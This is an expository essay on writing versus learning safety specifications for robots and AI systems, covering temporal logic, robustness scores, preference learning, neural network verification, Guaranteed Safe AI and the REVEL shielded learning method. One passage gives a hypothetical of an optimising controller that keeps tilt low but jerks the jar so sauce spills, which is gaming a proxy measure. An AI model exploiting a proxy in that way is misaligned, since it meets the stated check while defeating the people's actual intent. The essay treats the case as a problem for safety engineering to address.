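# Learned specifications versus hand-written logical constraints: choosing what a safe AI system must not do

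## Trajectories, specifications and proofs

A specification is a precise statement of which behaviour of a system is acceptable. Engineers need one before they can prove that a robot, a driverless car or some other AI system is safe, because a proof of safety is always a proof that the system meets a particular specification. They can write the specification by hand, usually in a logical language, or fit it to records of what people judge, prefer or do.

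Suppose a household robot has to carry an open jar of sauce across a kitchen. To do this safely, it should not drop the jar or tip it so far that sauce runs out. It should keep its distance from the child at the table, and perhaps it should not carry the jar open if it could put the lid on first. Writing these rules for a computer requires more precision, so someone has to decide how far is too far to tip and whether one drop on the floor is a spill.

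*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 200 simulated household tasks for robot arms, uses numerical limits to define tilting and spilling. A jar counts as upright if it tilts by no more than 30 degrees, but the limit is 15 degrees for a container with liquid in it. A spill counts once more than 15% of the simulated liquid has left the container. The 15% threshold is a person's choice that can't be derived from physics, and someone else could defend 5%.

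In the jar example, a state records the position of the arm, the tilt of the jar and where the sauce is at one moment. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, which Peng and colleagues write as τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T). A specification divides trajectories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It may include a goal, such as getting the jar to the far table. The parts that forbid something are constraints. Keeping them separate from the goal is useful because a robot can satisfy a constraint against spilling by never touching the jar, and so never reach the goal.

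The simplest constraint is a set of bad states. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, call this the failure set and explain that experts usually define it with a "margin function", whose value is negative exactly when the state is a failure. This is easy for collisions, where the function can be the distance to the obstacle minus the smallest permitted distance, but much harder for spilled sauce. Some states are not failures yet, but no action can prevent them from leading to one. If the robot jerks the jar hard enough, the sauce is already over the rim while the floor is still clean. A robot that checks only the present state will react too late, so it needs a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. Engineers can write a world model from the laws of physics or train one on recordings.

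### Always, eventually, until

"Put the lid on before you lift the jar" is a statement about order, and a list of bad snapshots is an awkward place to put it. Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, is a formal language for statements about time. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (∧, ∨ and ¬). Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, a safety benchmark for robots in kitchens and on tabletops, explain the main ones for runs that come to an end:

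- Always (G) means that a condition holds at every step of the run. "The robot never drops the jar" becomes G ¬dropped(jar).
- Eventually (F) means that a condition becomes true at some step before the run ends. "The jar gets to the far table" becomes F on(jar, far table).
- Until (U) means that one condition holds up to the moment another becomes true. "The grip stays steady until the robot lets go" becomes steady(grip) U released(jar).

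Operators can be nested, as when Huang and colleagues turn the last example into a standing rule by putting "always" (G) in front. The formula G (grasped → (stable grasp U released)) requires that whenever the robot grasps something, its grip stays stable until the release.

"Until" comes in two strengths, and the choice has consequences. Under the ordinary, strong version the second condition must actually come about, so a robot that leaves the open jar alone on the counter all day has broken the rule "on the table until closed". The weak version, W, drops that demand. Peng and colleagues use the weak one in their rule for jars:

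(on(jar, table) W closed(jar)) ∧ G intact(jar)

The formula requires the jar to stay on the table unless and until it is closed, and to be upright and off the floor at every step. Carrying the jar open therefore violates the rule from the moment the jar leaves the table. Someone who wants the sauce carried in an open jar needs a different formula, perhaps one that only limits tilt and bans spills.

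The formula also has a gap, because its left half no longer applies once the lid has closed for the first time. A robot could close the jar, open it again, carry it open across the room, and still satisfy every clause. A similar-looking but stricter formula, G (on(jar, table) ∨ closed(jar)), prevents this by requiring the jar to be on the table or closed at every step.

### Scoring how well a trajectory does

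Formulas about lids and grips are true or false, but much of what matters in robotics is a quantity, such as a distance or a speed. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) to handle such quantities. STL's basic statements are inequalities over measured signals, and its operators can have time limits. In the paper's electronics example, when a trigger rises, a signal must drop below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

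A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close a trajectory came to failing. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, plot two signals that both obey the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One of them barely obeys it, and a little random noise makes it fail. They use metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and propose measuring how far a signal can shift before the verdict changes. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, developed the scoring of STL formulas along these lines. The score is called the robustness of the trajectory.

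Suppose the robot must always keep at least 2 m away from the child, written G (d ≥ 2). At each moment the score is the distance minus 2. "Always" takes the minimum over time, so distances of 5, 3 and 2.5 m give 3, 1 and 0.5, and the trajectory scores +0.5. If the closest approach is 1.5 m, the trajectory scores −0.5, however far away the robot stays the rest of the time. "Eventually" takes the maximum instead. For "eventually come within 0.5 m of the far table", distances of 4, 2 and 0.2 m give −3.5, −1.5 and +0.3, so the trajectory scores +0.3. "And" takes the smaller of its two parts' scores. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that a positive score guarantees the trajectory satisfies the formula and a negative score guarantees that it violates it. A score of exactly zero does not determine which is true.

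Taking the minimum over time ignores duration, so a robot that hovers 2.5 m from the child for ten minutes scores the same as one that comes that close for a second. Taking the minimum across constraints makes the score depend on units. If the jar tilts by 12 degrees under a limit of 30, its margin is 18. If the clearance from the child has a margin of 0.5 m, the joint score is 0.5, set by clearance. If clearance is measured in centimetres instead, its margin becomes 50 and the joint score is 18, set by tilt. Somebody has to choose the scale, and that choice might change how trajectories rank by score, though not whether each is judged safe.

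### Verification and validation

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification matches what people want. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, repeats software engineer Barry Boehm's summary that verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?"

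The robot that closes the jar, reopens it and walks off would correctly pass verification against the weak-until formula. The fault is discovered only when a person looks at that trajectory and objects. The most obvious rule for driving has the same problem. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* points out that a car required only to avoid collisions does best to wait at the edge of the highway until no other vehicle is near, which is not a workable way to merge on a busy road. Many researchers hold that validation is harder than verification.

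A proof that an AI system is safe depends on the world model it uses. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), divides the work among a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. If the world model has the sauce thicker than it really is, the proof doesn't show that the system will satisfy the specification in the real kitchen. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to cover every effect that bears on the specification and, where possible, to err on the side of caution.

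One way engineers check a system against a formula is model checking, in which a program goes through every state that a model of the system can reach and tests whether the formula holds there. Luckcuck cites work by Webster and colleagues, who checked the software of a pilotless aircraft against the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air. Model checking is automatic, and a failed check usually produces a counterexample, a run that breaks the rule. But the number of states can grow too large for any computer to check.

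Theorem proving derives the property by logical steps from a description of the system, so it can cover infinitely many states, such as every possible position and speed. Mitsch and colleagues used it to prove that a ground rover keeps clear of stationary and moving obstacles. Their software found 85% of the proof steps automatically. The method takes more expertise than model checking, and its results are harder to explain to people who don't know the mathematics.

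A runtime monitor compares the actual run with the formula step by step. It proves nothing in advance, but it helps where nobody can model the surroundings accurately enough for a proof. The monitor of Peng and colleagues records a violation and lets the run continue. Other monitors trigger a stop, and a safety filter, or shield, replaces an action that could lead to failure before the robot takes it. A monitor can detect a dropped jar at once, but if the rule is that the jar must "eventually" reach the table, it cannot report a violation during the run because the jar could still get there. For that reason, the released rules in ManiGuard contain only "always" and weak "until".

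### Judgements that people can supply

All of these methods need a formula or a failure set, but a person may be able to recognise a spill without being able to define one. In that case, researchers can collect people's judgements and fit a specification to them. A specification that comes wholly or partly from such data is a learned specification.

The simplest judgement a person can give is a label, which marks a moment or a whole run as safe or unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues train a classifier on camera images with such labels and use it in place of an expert-designed margin function. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) treats labels as the two-valued case of ratings, which can also run from 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, the person sees two trajectories and picks the better one, and the recorded choices are called preference data. Comparisons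 are popular because researchers assume that people find them easier than absolute scores. People can also demonstrate the task by doing it themselves, or correct the system as it acts, for instance by pushing a robot's arm to a better position while it moves.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons, demonstrations and use of the off switch as choices among trajectories. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have performed. A person who switches the robot off chooses what it has done so far, followed by standing still, over whatever it was about to do. The weakness is that the learner has to guess the options. Someone who carries a jar around a rug may be protecting the rug, or a chair may have blocked the way across it.

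One demonstration can teach more than one comparison, but enough comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations do. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the first point with a small grid containing a rug and a goal, where the task is to recover a reward function, a rule that gives every trajectory a numerical score. Comparing a path over the rug with a path around it rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug, but gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. A single demonstration settles both the rug and the goal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity overall, because they can rank any two trajectories, whereas a demonstration only ranks a trajectory against others from the same starting state. The proof assumes that every answer is correct, but people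 make mistakes and disagree.

The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every trajectory gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose a slow, level carry of the jar has a score of 2 and a fast, sloshing one a score of 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 will choose the slow carry. Equal scores give 50, and a gap of 2 gives 88. Learning works backwards from choices to scores. If 73 people in 100 chose the slow carry, the gap between the scores must be about 1. With thousands of comparisons, a computer adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as it can make them. Metz and colleagues use a neural network that scores each step and adds up the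 scores, so it can also score trajectories that nobody has judged. They multiply the scores by a factor β that represents how reliably people pick the better option.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, so scores from comparisons have no natural zero, whereas STL robustness is positive when the specification is satisfied and negative when it is violated. If both carries spilled sauce, one still wins the comparison, and the data don't show that neither was acceptable. A constraint needs a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, so someone has to set it separately, with safe/unsafe labels or a threshold.

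Whoever decides what a robot or a car must never do can write the rule as a formula or fit it to people's judgments, choices and demonstrations. What are the advantages and disadvantages of fitting the rule instead of writing it by hand?

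## Why choosing the specification is argued to be harder than proving it

People who want to fit safety rules to human judgements often start from a claim about where the hard work lies. Computers keep getting better at proving that a system obeys a rule, the claim goes, but they give much less help in finding the right rule. The argument has four steps:

1. A proof shows that a model satisfies a formula. Logicians write this as M ⊨ φ, where M is the model of the system and its surroundings and φ, the Greek letter phi, is the formula.
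2. Safety in the real world needs more than that. M has to cover everything that the system and its surroundings can actually do, and φ has to rule out everything that people would call unsafe.
3. The proof gives no evidence for either, because it takes M and φ as its starting points.
4. Faster computers and better algorithms make proofs cheaper, but they don't tell anyone what to put in φ.

Almost everyone accepts that a proof takes the model M and the specification φ as given. They disagree about whether proofs are really becoming easy to produce, and whether M is a bigger obstacle than φ.

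A 1993 plane crash shows how a system can meet its specification and still fail. An Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain and needed its spoilers and reverse thrust to slow down. The designers wanted these locked in flight, where using them could be fatal. The software couldn't detect flight directly, so it relied on signals from the landing gear, including whether the wheels were turning. On the wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water. The software kept the spoilers and reverse thrust locked for several seconds after touchdown, as its specification required, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, killing two people. The specification treated still wheels as a sign that the aircraft was in the air, which is correct only if wheels always turn on the ground.

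### Difficult or merely expensive

Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at the formal methods research company Galois, distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones in the essay *Specifications Don't Exist*, which grew out of a talk in late 2024. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler (a program that translates other programs into instructions a machine can run), would be merely expensive. Researchers have already verified a different compiler, so the job would take a vast amount of money and a great many mathematicians, but few new ideas. Verifying a web browser would be difficult, because nobody can say formally what a web browser is.

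The essay's main example is the PDF document format, which should be easy to specify because it has a written standard, an association that maintains it, and many sample files. Galois spent several years trying to formalise the format for DARPA, the US military's research agency. In a large collection of PDFs, some files clearly followed the standard and some were clearly malicious, but the team could not classify most of them. When a file won't open, people blame the program, so developers make every PDF reader repair faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Galois's final specification does not describe what real PDF readers do, or what everyone agrees they should do.

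Dodds thinks most systems are like this. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) are exceptions, since they have clear boundaries and people agree on what they are for. Formal verification has had its successes with these exceptions.

This argument is about complete specifications, and a safety constraint is only a partial one. The essay mentions the programming language Rust, whose compiler guarantees that a program won't make memory errors, whatever else it does. Similarly, nobody needs a full description of a household robot to forbid it to drop a jar. But PDF was hard to specify both because it was large and because people couldn't agree which files were good and which were bad, and "spill" has a similarly unclear boundary.

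Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about AI in the Alignment Newsletter in 2020, while commenting on a paper about a learning controller that provably stays within hand-written limits. Shah said the real challenge in using formal verification to align AI with what people want is handling "fuzzy specifications". The paper's method keeps a set of states proved safe for the current controller and updates the set as the controller learns. Shah suggested that human feedback could help establish and update such sets, creating an expanding whitelist of states that the controller may visit. Nobody would then have to define safety completely at the outset.

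A whitelist is a cautious choice because it forbids every state until someone approves it. As a result, the robot can do very little at first, and people have many states to approve.

Cameras make the problem worse. "Brake if there is a pedestrian ahead" would need a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly those images with a pedestrian in them, and nobody has such a formula. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports that Matthew Dwyer raised this difficulty with raw sensor data at a seminar in September 2025. One answer, from Berkeley computer scientist Sanjit Seshia, is to specify the whole car instead of its vision software. The position paper he co-wrote with Dalrymple and colleagues also discusses this approach. "Keep at least 2 m from everything" doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. This makes φ easier but M harder, because a proof about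 the whole car has to assume something about how often, and how badly, the vision software misjudges a distance.

*It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, makes the same point about ordinary software. It says that specifications tend to be ambiguous, inconsistent and constantly changing, and that errors turn up in them at least as often as in the code. It attributes the alarming bugs that people still find in formally verified software to the "specification gap", the mismatch between a specification and the reality it describes.

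Its remedy, though, makes specification sound like a problem that enough labor would solve. It estimates that 25 people working for four or five years, or 100 to 120 person-years, could produce eight to ten reusable specifications for the core of the world's software. The candidates include processor instruction sets, operating systems and databases, which overlap heavily with the exceptions on Dodds's list, so we can't infer much from the estimate about writing specifications for kitchens.

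Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues that no specification of an ambiguous idea like harm can ever be complete. The argument uses information theory. Let H(O) be the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an outcome is harmful, and I(O; I) the part of that uncertainty that the specification removes. The theorem is that

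I(O; I) < H(O)

If half of all outcomes are harmful, the uncertainty H(O) is 1 bit. A specification that matches the true verdict 90% of the time, and is equally likely to be wrong about harmful and harmless outcomes, removes about 0.53 bits of that uncertainty.

The theorem is less damaging than it looks. Its inequality holds whenever the specification leaves some doubt about what is harmful, and calling harm "ambiguous" more or less assumes that doubt already. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, so a rule that forbids every harmful outcome and many harmless ones counts as incomplete even though it is safe.

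### A scale for specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues, who call their approach Guaranteed Safe AI, accept that specifications are hard to get. They rank the ways of getting one on a scale from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | Where the specification comes from |
|---|---|
| 0 | There isn't one |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by intuition and preference |
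| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Logical formulas in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | Formulas that AI builds out of parts, all of which people have audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety, at great effort |
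| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts |

The scale can rank a partly learned specification above a hand-written one. The rule "never spill", G ¬spilled, is a level 4 specification when a neural network has learned from labelled examples what counts as spilled. This places it one step above a hand-written limit on tilt. But the ranking assumes that each method succeeds, and a network that misses half the spills would be worse than a tilt limit.

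One way to get a specification is to learn a reward function from human data and then base proofs on it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited data often fits several reward functions equally well. They add that the learning methods are very sensitive to assumptions about how people choose, and that people usually can't interpret the learned function.

Another option is to replace a vague idea with something measurable that usually goes along with it. This runs into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The better a system is at optimising, the more accurate its specification has to be. Suppose engineers use tilt as a stand-in for spilling. The two go together when people carry jars, but a controller that searches for the fastest carry may hold the jar level and jerk it sideways until the sauce slops over the rim.

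A designer can also ask for more than safety requires, for instance by giving an AI system no incentive to influence the outside world. AI could help too, by proposing specifications, criticising them, or finding cases where two candidates disagree. The last idea is close to learning from human judgements. If one rule limits tilt to 15 degrees and another forbids losing more than 15% of the liquid, a program can search for a run that breaks only one of them, and a person can then judge whether that run is acceptable.

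One of the paper's examples shows how much is left to do. The specification for household robots lists chores and requires safe movement around people, "ensuring no harm comes to humans", but it includes no formula.

### How hard is the proof?

Dodds hypothesizes that once a good specification exists, verifying a system is expensive but not difficult. The evidence comes from compilers and microkernels, and neural networks would be a much harder test of the hypothesis.

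*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty comes from the network's units. A common kind, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If we fix which units do which, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which computers handle easily. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of settings. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one at a time.

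The Reluplex algorithm allows a unit's input and output to temporarily violate its activation function while it searches for a solution. It repairs these violations as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues often found that only about 10% of the units needed splitting.

They tested the program on ACAS Xu, a system that tells pilotless aircraft how to avoid collisions. For a prototype, engineers replaced the system's original advice table, which took up more than 2 gigabytes, with 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and the two speeds. It scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the option with the lowest score is chosen. For each property,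 the program searched for an input that violated it. Showing that no such input existed proved the property.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proof for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 hours |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proof for 1, counterexample for 35 | 23 hours |
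| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proof for all | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proof | 5 hours |
| If the vertical gap is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | n/a |
| If the vertical gap is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

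The 35 counterexamples in the second row are good evidence that specifications are the weak point. The networks had broken the rule, but people later decided the behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so if an aircraft is already turning, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. On this account, the proof method worked and the rule was wrong. A less charitable reading is that people relaxed the rule because the networks had failed it, and there is no mathematical way to tell which reading is right.

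These properties also relate inputs only to advice, not to what happens to the aircraft afterwards. Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to show that following the advice prevents collisions.

Verifiers have improved a lot since 2017, but it is easy to overstate how much. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 25 sets of problems, which still include the ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, around ten thousand times as many. The organisers chose that network as a test, so its size doesn't by itself show what verifiers can prove, and some of the questions about it concern changes to a single pixel. Another network has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

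Verification has achieved less on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. One set of problems in the contest is devoted to vision transformers, but these networks have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because the team that proposed them shrank them to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Two other sets include larger networks that contain vision transformers, but those networks have only four or five inputs. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. At the September 2025 seminar, Taylor Johnson proposed verifying a language model with a billion parameters as a grand challenge, and asked in the proposal's title what anyone would verify about it.

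That question applies to the smaller networks too. In many of the contest's image problems, the task is to determine whether a network keeps the same label when someone slightly changes the pixels of an existing picture. A network could pass on every picture in the test and still misread a new sign. Researchers chose a property they could write down, so even a successful proof leaves them without the harder specification, which would have to define a traffic sign.

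Shah didn't think proof was a solved problem either. The same issue of the Alignment Newsletter says verification must require significantly less computation before it is feasible for large networks. It describes a method whose running time per iteration grows in proportion to the problem's size, rather than to its sixth power. On one network that reads handwritten digits, the method could guarantee correct answers under small changes for 87.8% of images, compared with 0.4% for the older linear methods.

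The premise that proof is tractable therefore holds for small controllers and some conventional software, but not for large networks. Designers can avoid this problem by having the verifier check an AI system's output instead of the system itself, which Dalrymple and colleagues allow. A robot's neural network might have billions of parameters, but the arm movement it proposes is a short list of positions and speeds, which a verifier can check against φ before the arm moves.

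### When AI writes the proofs

Dodds expects AI to make proofs abundant and easy to produce, and predicts that engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. "Even Claude can't tell us what to want," Dodds writes, referring to Anthropic's AI model. AI systems now write proofs of hard mathematical theorems that computer proof checkers accept, so the forecast of abundant proofs looks much less speculative than it did in 2024.

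Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because the statement of a famous theorem exists before its proof does, and specialists agree on what it means. The owner of a large software system may have no such agreed statement. Dodds reports that clients asked for a specification have produced anything from two slides to 7,000 pages of prose. When Galois finds that the system does something the specification forbids, clients often answer that it doesn't matter.

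Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people can accept a machine-checked proof without understanding it or trusting the AI that wrote it. They still have to understand the formula being proved. If φ mistakenly says "locked while the wheels are still", a perfect proof will only show that the system meets the mistaken specification.

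Cheap AI labour doesn't change the NP-completeness result either. Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but proving that none exists may require working through an enormous number of cases, such as the 1.5 million case splits behind the 110-hour result for ACAS Xu. A better prover may find shortcuts for a particular network, but a short proof isn't guaranteed to exist.

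AI systems have had trouble writing specifications. At the September 2025 seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed described an experiment in which people and AI agents were both asked to design adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced documents with correct syntax, but they lost track of context, committed to details too early and let the meaning of terms drift. Castillo-Effen calls the results "specifictions". *It's the Specification, Stupid!* reports that language models trying to formalise standards documents also give convincing but wrong results, and make up some of the contents. Both findings are about models that newer ones have since overtaken, so they are weak evidence about what AI can do now.

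One of the seminar's working groups warned of a problem that better models won't automatically fix. If the same model writes both the code and the specification, both can contain the same misunderstanding, and the proof will still succeed. The group favored using language models to translate between notations and to offer several readings of an ambiguous requirement, but wanted people to choose among the readings.

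Dodds and the *Communications* article both say that specification is the harder problem in verified software, but they argue from experience, and neither gives figures for how a project's time divides between specification and proof. The closest thing to a measurement is Pamela Zave's statement to the seminar that 62% of the code in one large formal model of computer networks is there purely for validation, though this is a single model by a careful author. Chechik and colleagues add that researchers have built many tools that take a specification as input, but have done relatively little work on where the specification comes from. If so, specification may look harder than it is, partly because researchers have neglected it.

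### Is the world model harder still?

Some critics think the whole argument is about the wrong problem. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that Guaranteed Safe AI moves the problem of safety rather than solving it, since someone then has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, likes formal verification as one method among several but objects to exaggerated claims about it.

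Part of the complaint is about proof itself. Even a small modern model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Computers also round numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact can be wrong about the program that actually runs. Katz and colleagues admit that their verifier rounds too, and that they had no guarantee that rounding never led to a false result.

Hatfield-Dodds takes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to mean that machines that make DNA must prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what all the DNA already in humans does. A further difficulty is that a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the physical machine matches the design, with no faulty parts and no tampering.

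Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Omohundro and Nora Ammann, anticipated much of this. Their broadest answer is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that other people can inspect them. They also say that the model doesn't have to be exact. Instead of predicting what a child will do, it can allow for the child stepping in any direction at up to some maximum speed, and the proof then has to hold for every possibility. This can work well, but if the model allows for too many possibilities, the robot can't do anything useful because no useful action can be proved safe.

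Uncertainty about the model also weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. Over that time, the guaranteed probability is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, which the proof can't supply.

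Omohundro answers that, under the DNA proposal, a body such as a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. The machine was never meant to work out which sequences are safe. The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues suggests a similar goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Neither version needs a simulation of the human body, because both change φ from "harmless" to a list of sequences. But someone then has to decide what goes on the list.

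The kitchen example involves the same trade-off. A limit on tilt needs only a model of the arm and the jar. A rule against spilling is closer to what people care about, but it also needs a model of the sauce. The disagreement over whether M or φ is harder therefore looks partly like a disagreement over which of them to make harder.

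## A learning controller proved to stay within hand-written limits

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) prompted Shah's idea of a whitelist. It describes REVEL, a method for keeping a controller safe while it is still learning, and deals with tasks in which both M and φ were fairly easy to write.

The controller learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. Some of the actions it tries will be bad, which could be disastrous in a real car or robot. REVEL therefore has to guarantee that every version of the controller is safe, including the early ones.

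### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart that can brake at 2 m/s² at most is rolling towards a wall at 4 m/s, and the rule is that it must not touch the wall. Stopping from speed v with braking b takes v²/2b metres, which here is 16/4 = 4 m. If the cart is only 3 m away, it hasn't broken the rule yet, but it will hit the wall at 2 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

A proof therefore needs a stricter condition than the rule itself. An inductive safety invariant is a set of states with three properties:

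- It contains every state in which a run can start.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, the controller can only reach other states in the set.

A run that starts inside such a set never leaves it, and so never becomes unsafe. For the cart, the invariant is d > v²/4, where d is the distance to the wall. While the cart brakes at 2 m/s², both sides of the inequality shrink at the same rate, so a cart that starts with enough room to stop will still have enough as it slows. The invariant allows a cart that is 3 m away at 3 m/s, which needs 2.25 m to stop, but excludes one that is 3 m away at 4 m/s.

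The third property has to hold in the worst case. If the brakes are sometimes as weak as 1.6 m/s², the cart can need 5 m to stop from 4 m/s, so the invariant must exclude any position closer than that at that speed.

REVEL's shield combines an invariant with a simple controller that provably keeps the cart inside it. At each step, a monitor computes every state that the neural network's action could lead to. If all of them are in the invariant, the cart takes that action. Otherwise it takes the simple controller's action.

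Say the cart makes a decision every 0.2 seconds and is 5 m from the wall, still moving at 4 m/s. The network proposes to coast. That would leave 4.2 m, which is enough room to stop, so the shield allows it. Coasting again would leave 3.4 m, which is too little, so the shield brakes.

This means nobody has to prove anything about the network, which matters because Anderson and colleagues report that the best existing verifiers could not verify any of their networks within half an hour.

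### The learning loop

In earlier methods of this kind, engineers computed a shield before learning began and never changed it. If that shield was too cautious, the network could not learn anything bolder. REVEL rebuilds the shield as the network improves:

1. A person writes a first controller that is simple enough to verify, along with an invariant that proves it safe.
2. A neural network learns to imitate this controller.
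3. The network improves through reinforcement learning, with the shield switched on.
4. A program searches for a new simple controller that behaves as much like the improved network as possible while remaining provably safe.
5. A verifier finds an invariant for the new controller. The two together become the new shield, and the loop returns to step 2.

The simple controllers are "symbolic", meaning they are short formulas. Each one divides the possible states into regions, and within a region it computes the action as a weighted sum of measurements such as distance and speed. The verifier tracks ranges of states instead of single ones, for example every distance from 6 to 7 m combined with every speed from 3 to 4 m/s. From each range, it calculates another that is certain to contain every possible next state. These ranges can include states the system would never reach, so the verifier sometimes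 fails to prove that a safe controller is safe. But it won't approve a controller that is unsafe in the model.

Suppose the cart's first controller brakes at only 1 m/s². It needs 8 m to stop from 4 m/s, so the first invariant excludes a cart that is 6 m from the wall at that speed. Inside the invariant, the network's actions are unrestricted, and it learns to brake harder. The next symbolic controller copies the harder braking, and the verifier can then prove the 4 m invariant. The cart may now enter states that the first invariant excluded, although the rule about the wall hasn't changed.

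An invariant doesn't have to grow this way, because it is specific to one controller, and the next controller's invariant may cover different states. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah counted this specificity as a strength. Any one controller visits only a small fraction of possible states, so a shield made for it is easier to compute and can be more permissive than one that has to work everywhere.

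### Ten simulated tasks

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with two learning methods that have no such proof. The first, DDPG, is a general method to which they added a penalty for breaking the safety rule. The second, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), is designed to keep the expected number of violations below a limit. The table gives the average number of violations per training run.

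| Task | Unsafe states | DDPG | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | Past the top of the hill on the left | 0 | 3.6 |
| road | Over the speed limit | 0 | 0 |
| road-2d | Over the speed limit | 113.4 | 70.8 |
| noisy-road | Over the speed limit | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 |
| noisy-road-2d | Over the speed limit | 107.4 | 0 |
| obstacle | Inside an obstacle beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| obstacle2 | Inside an obstacle on the route | 96 | 118.6 |
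| pendulum | Swinging too fast | 92.4 | 9,906 |
| acc (cruise control) | Touching the car in front | 4 | 673 |
| car-racing | Inside an obstacle that the car must circle | 4,956.2 | 22.4 |

The paper gives no count of safety violations for REVEL, whose safety follows from the proof if the hand-written model covers everything the simulator can do. The guarantee in these experiments is also weaker than the definition of an invariant suggests, because it covers only a fixed number of steps from any state in the invariant.

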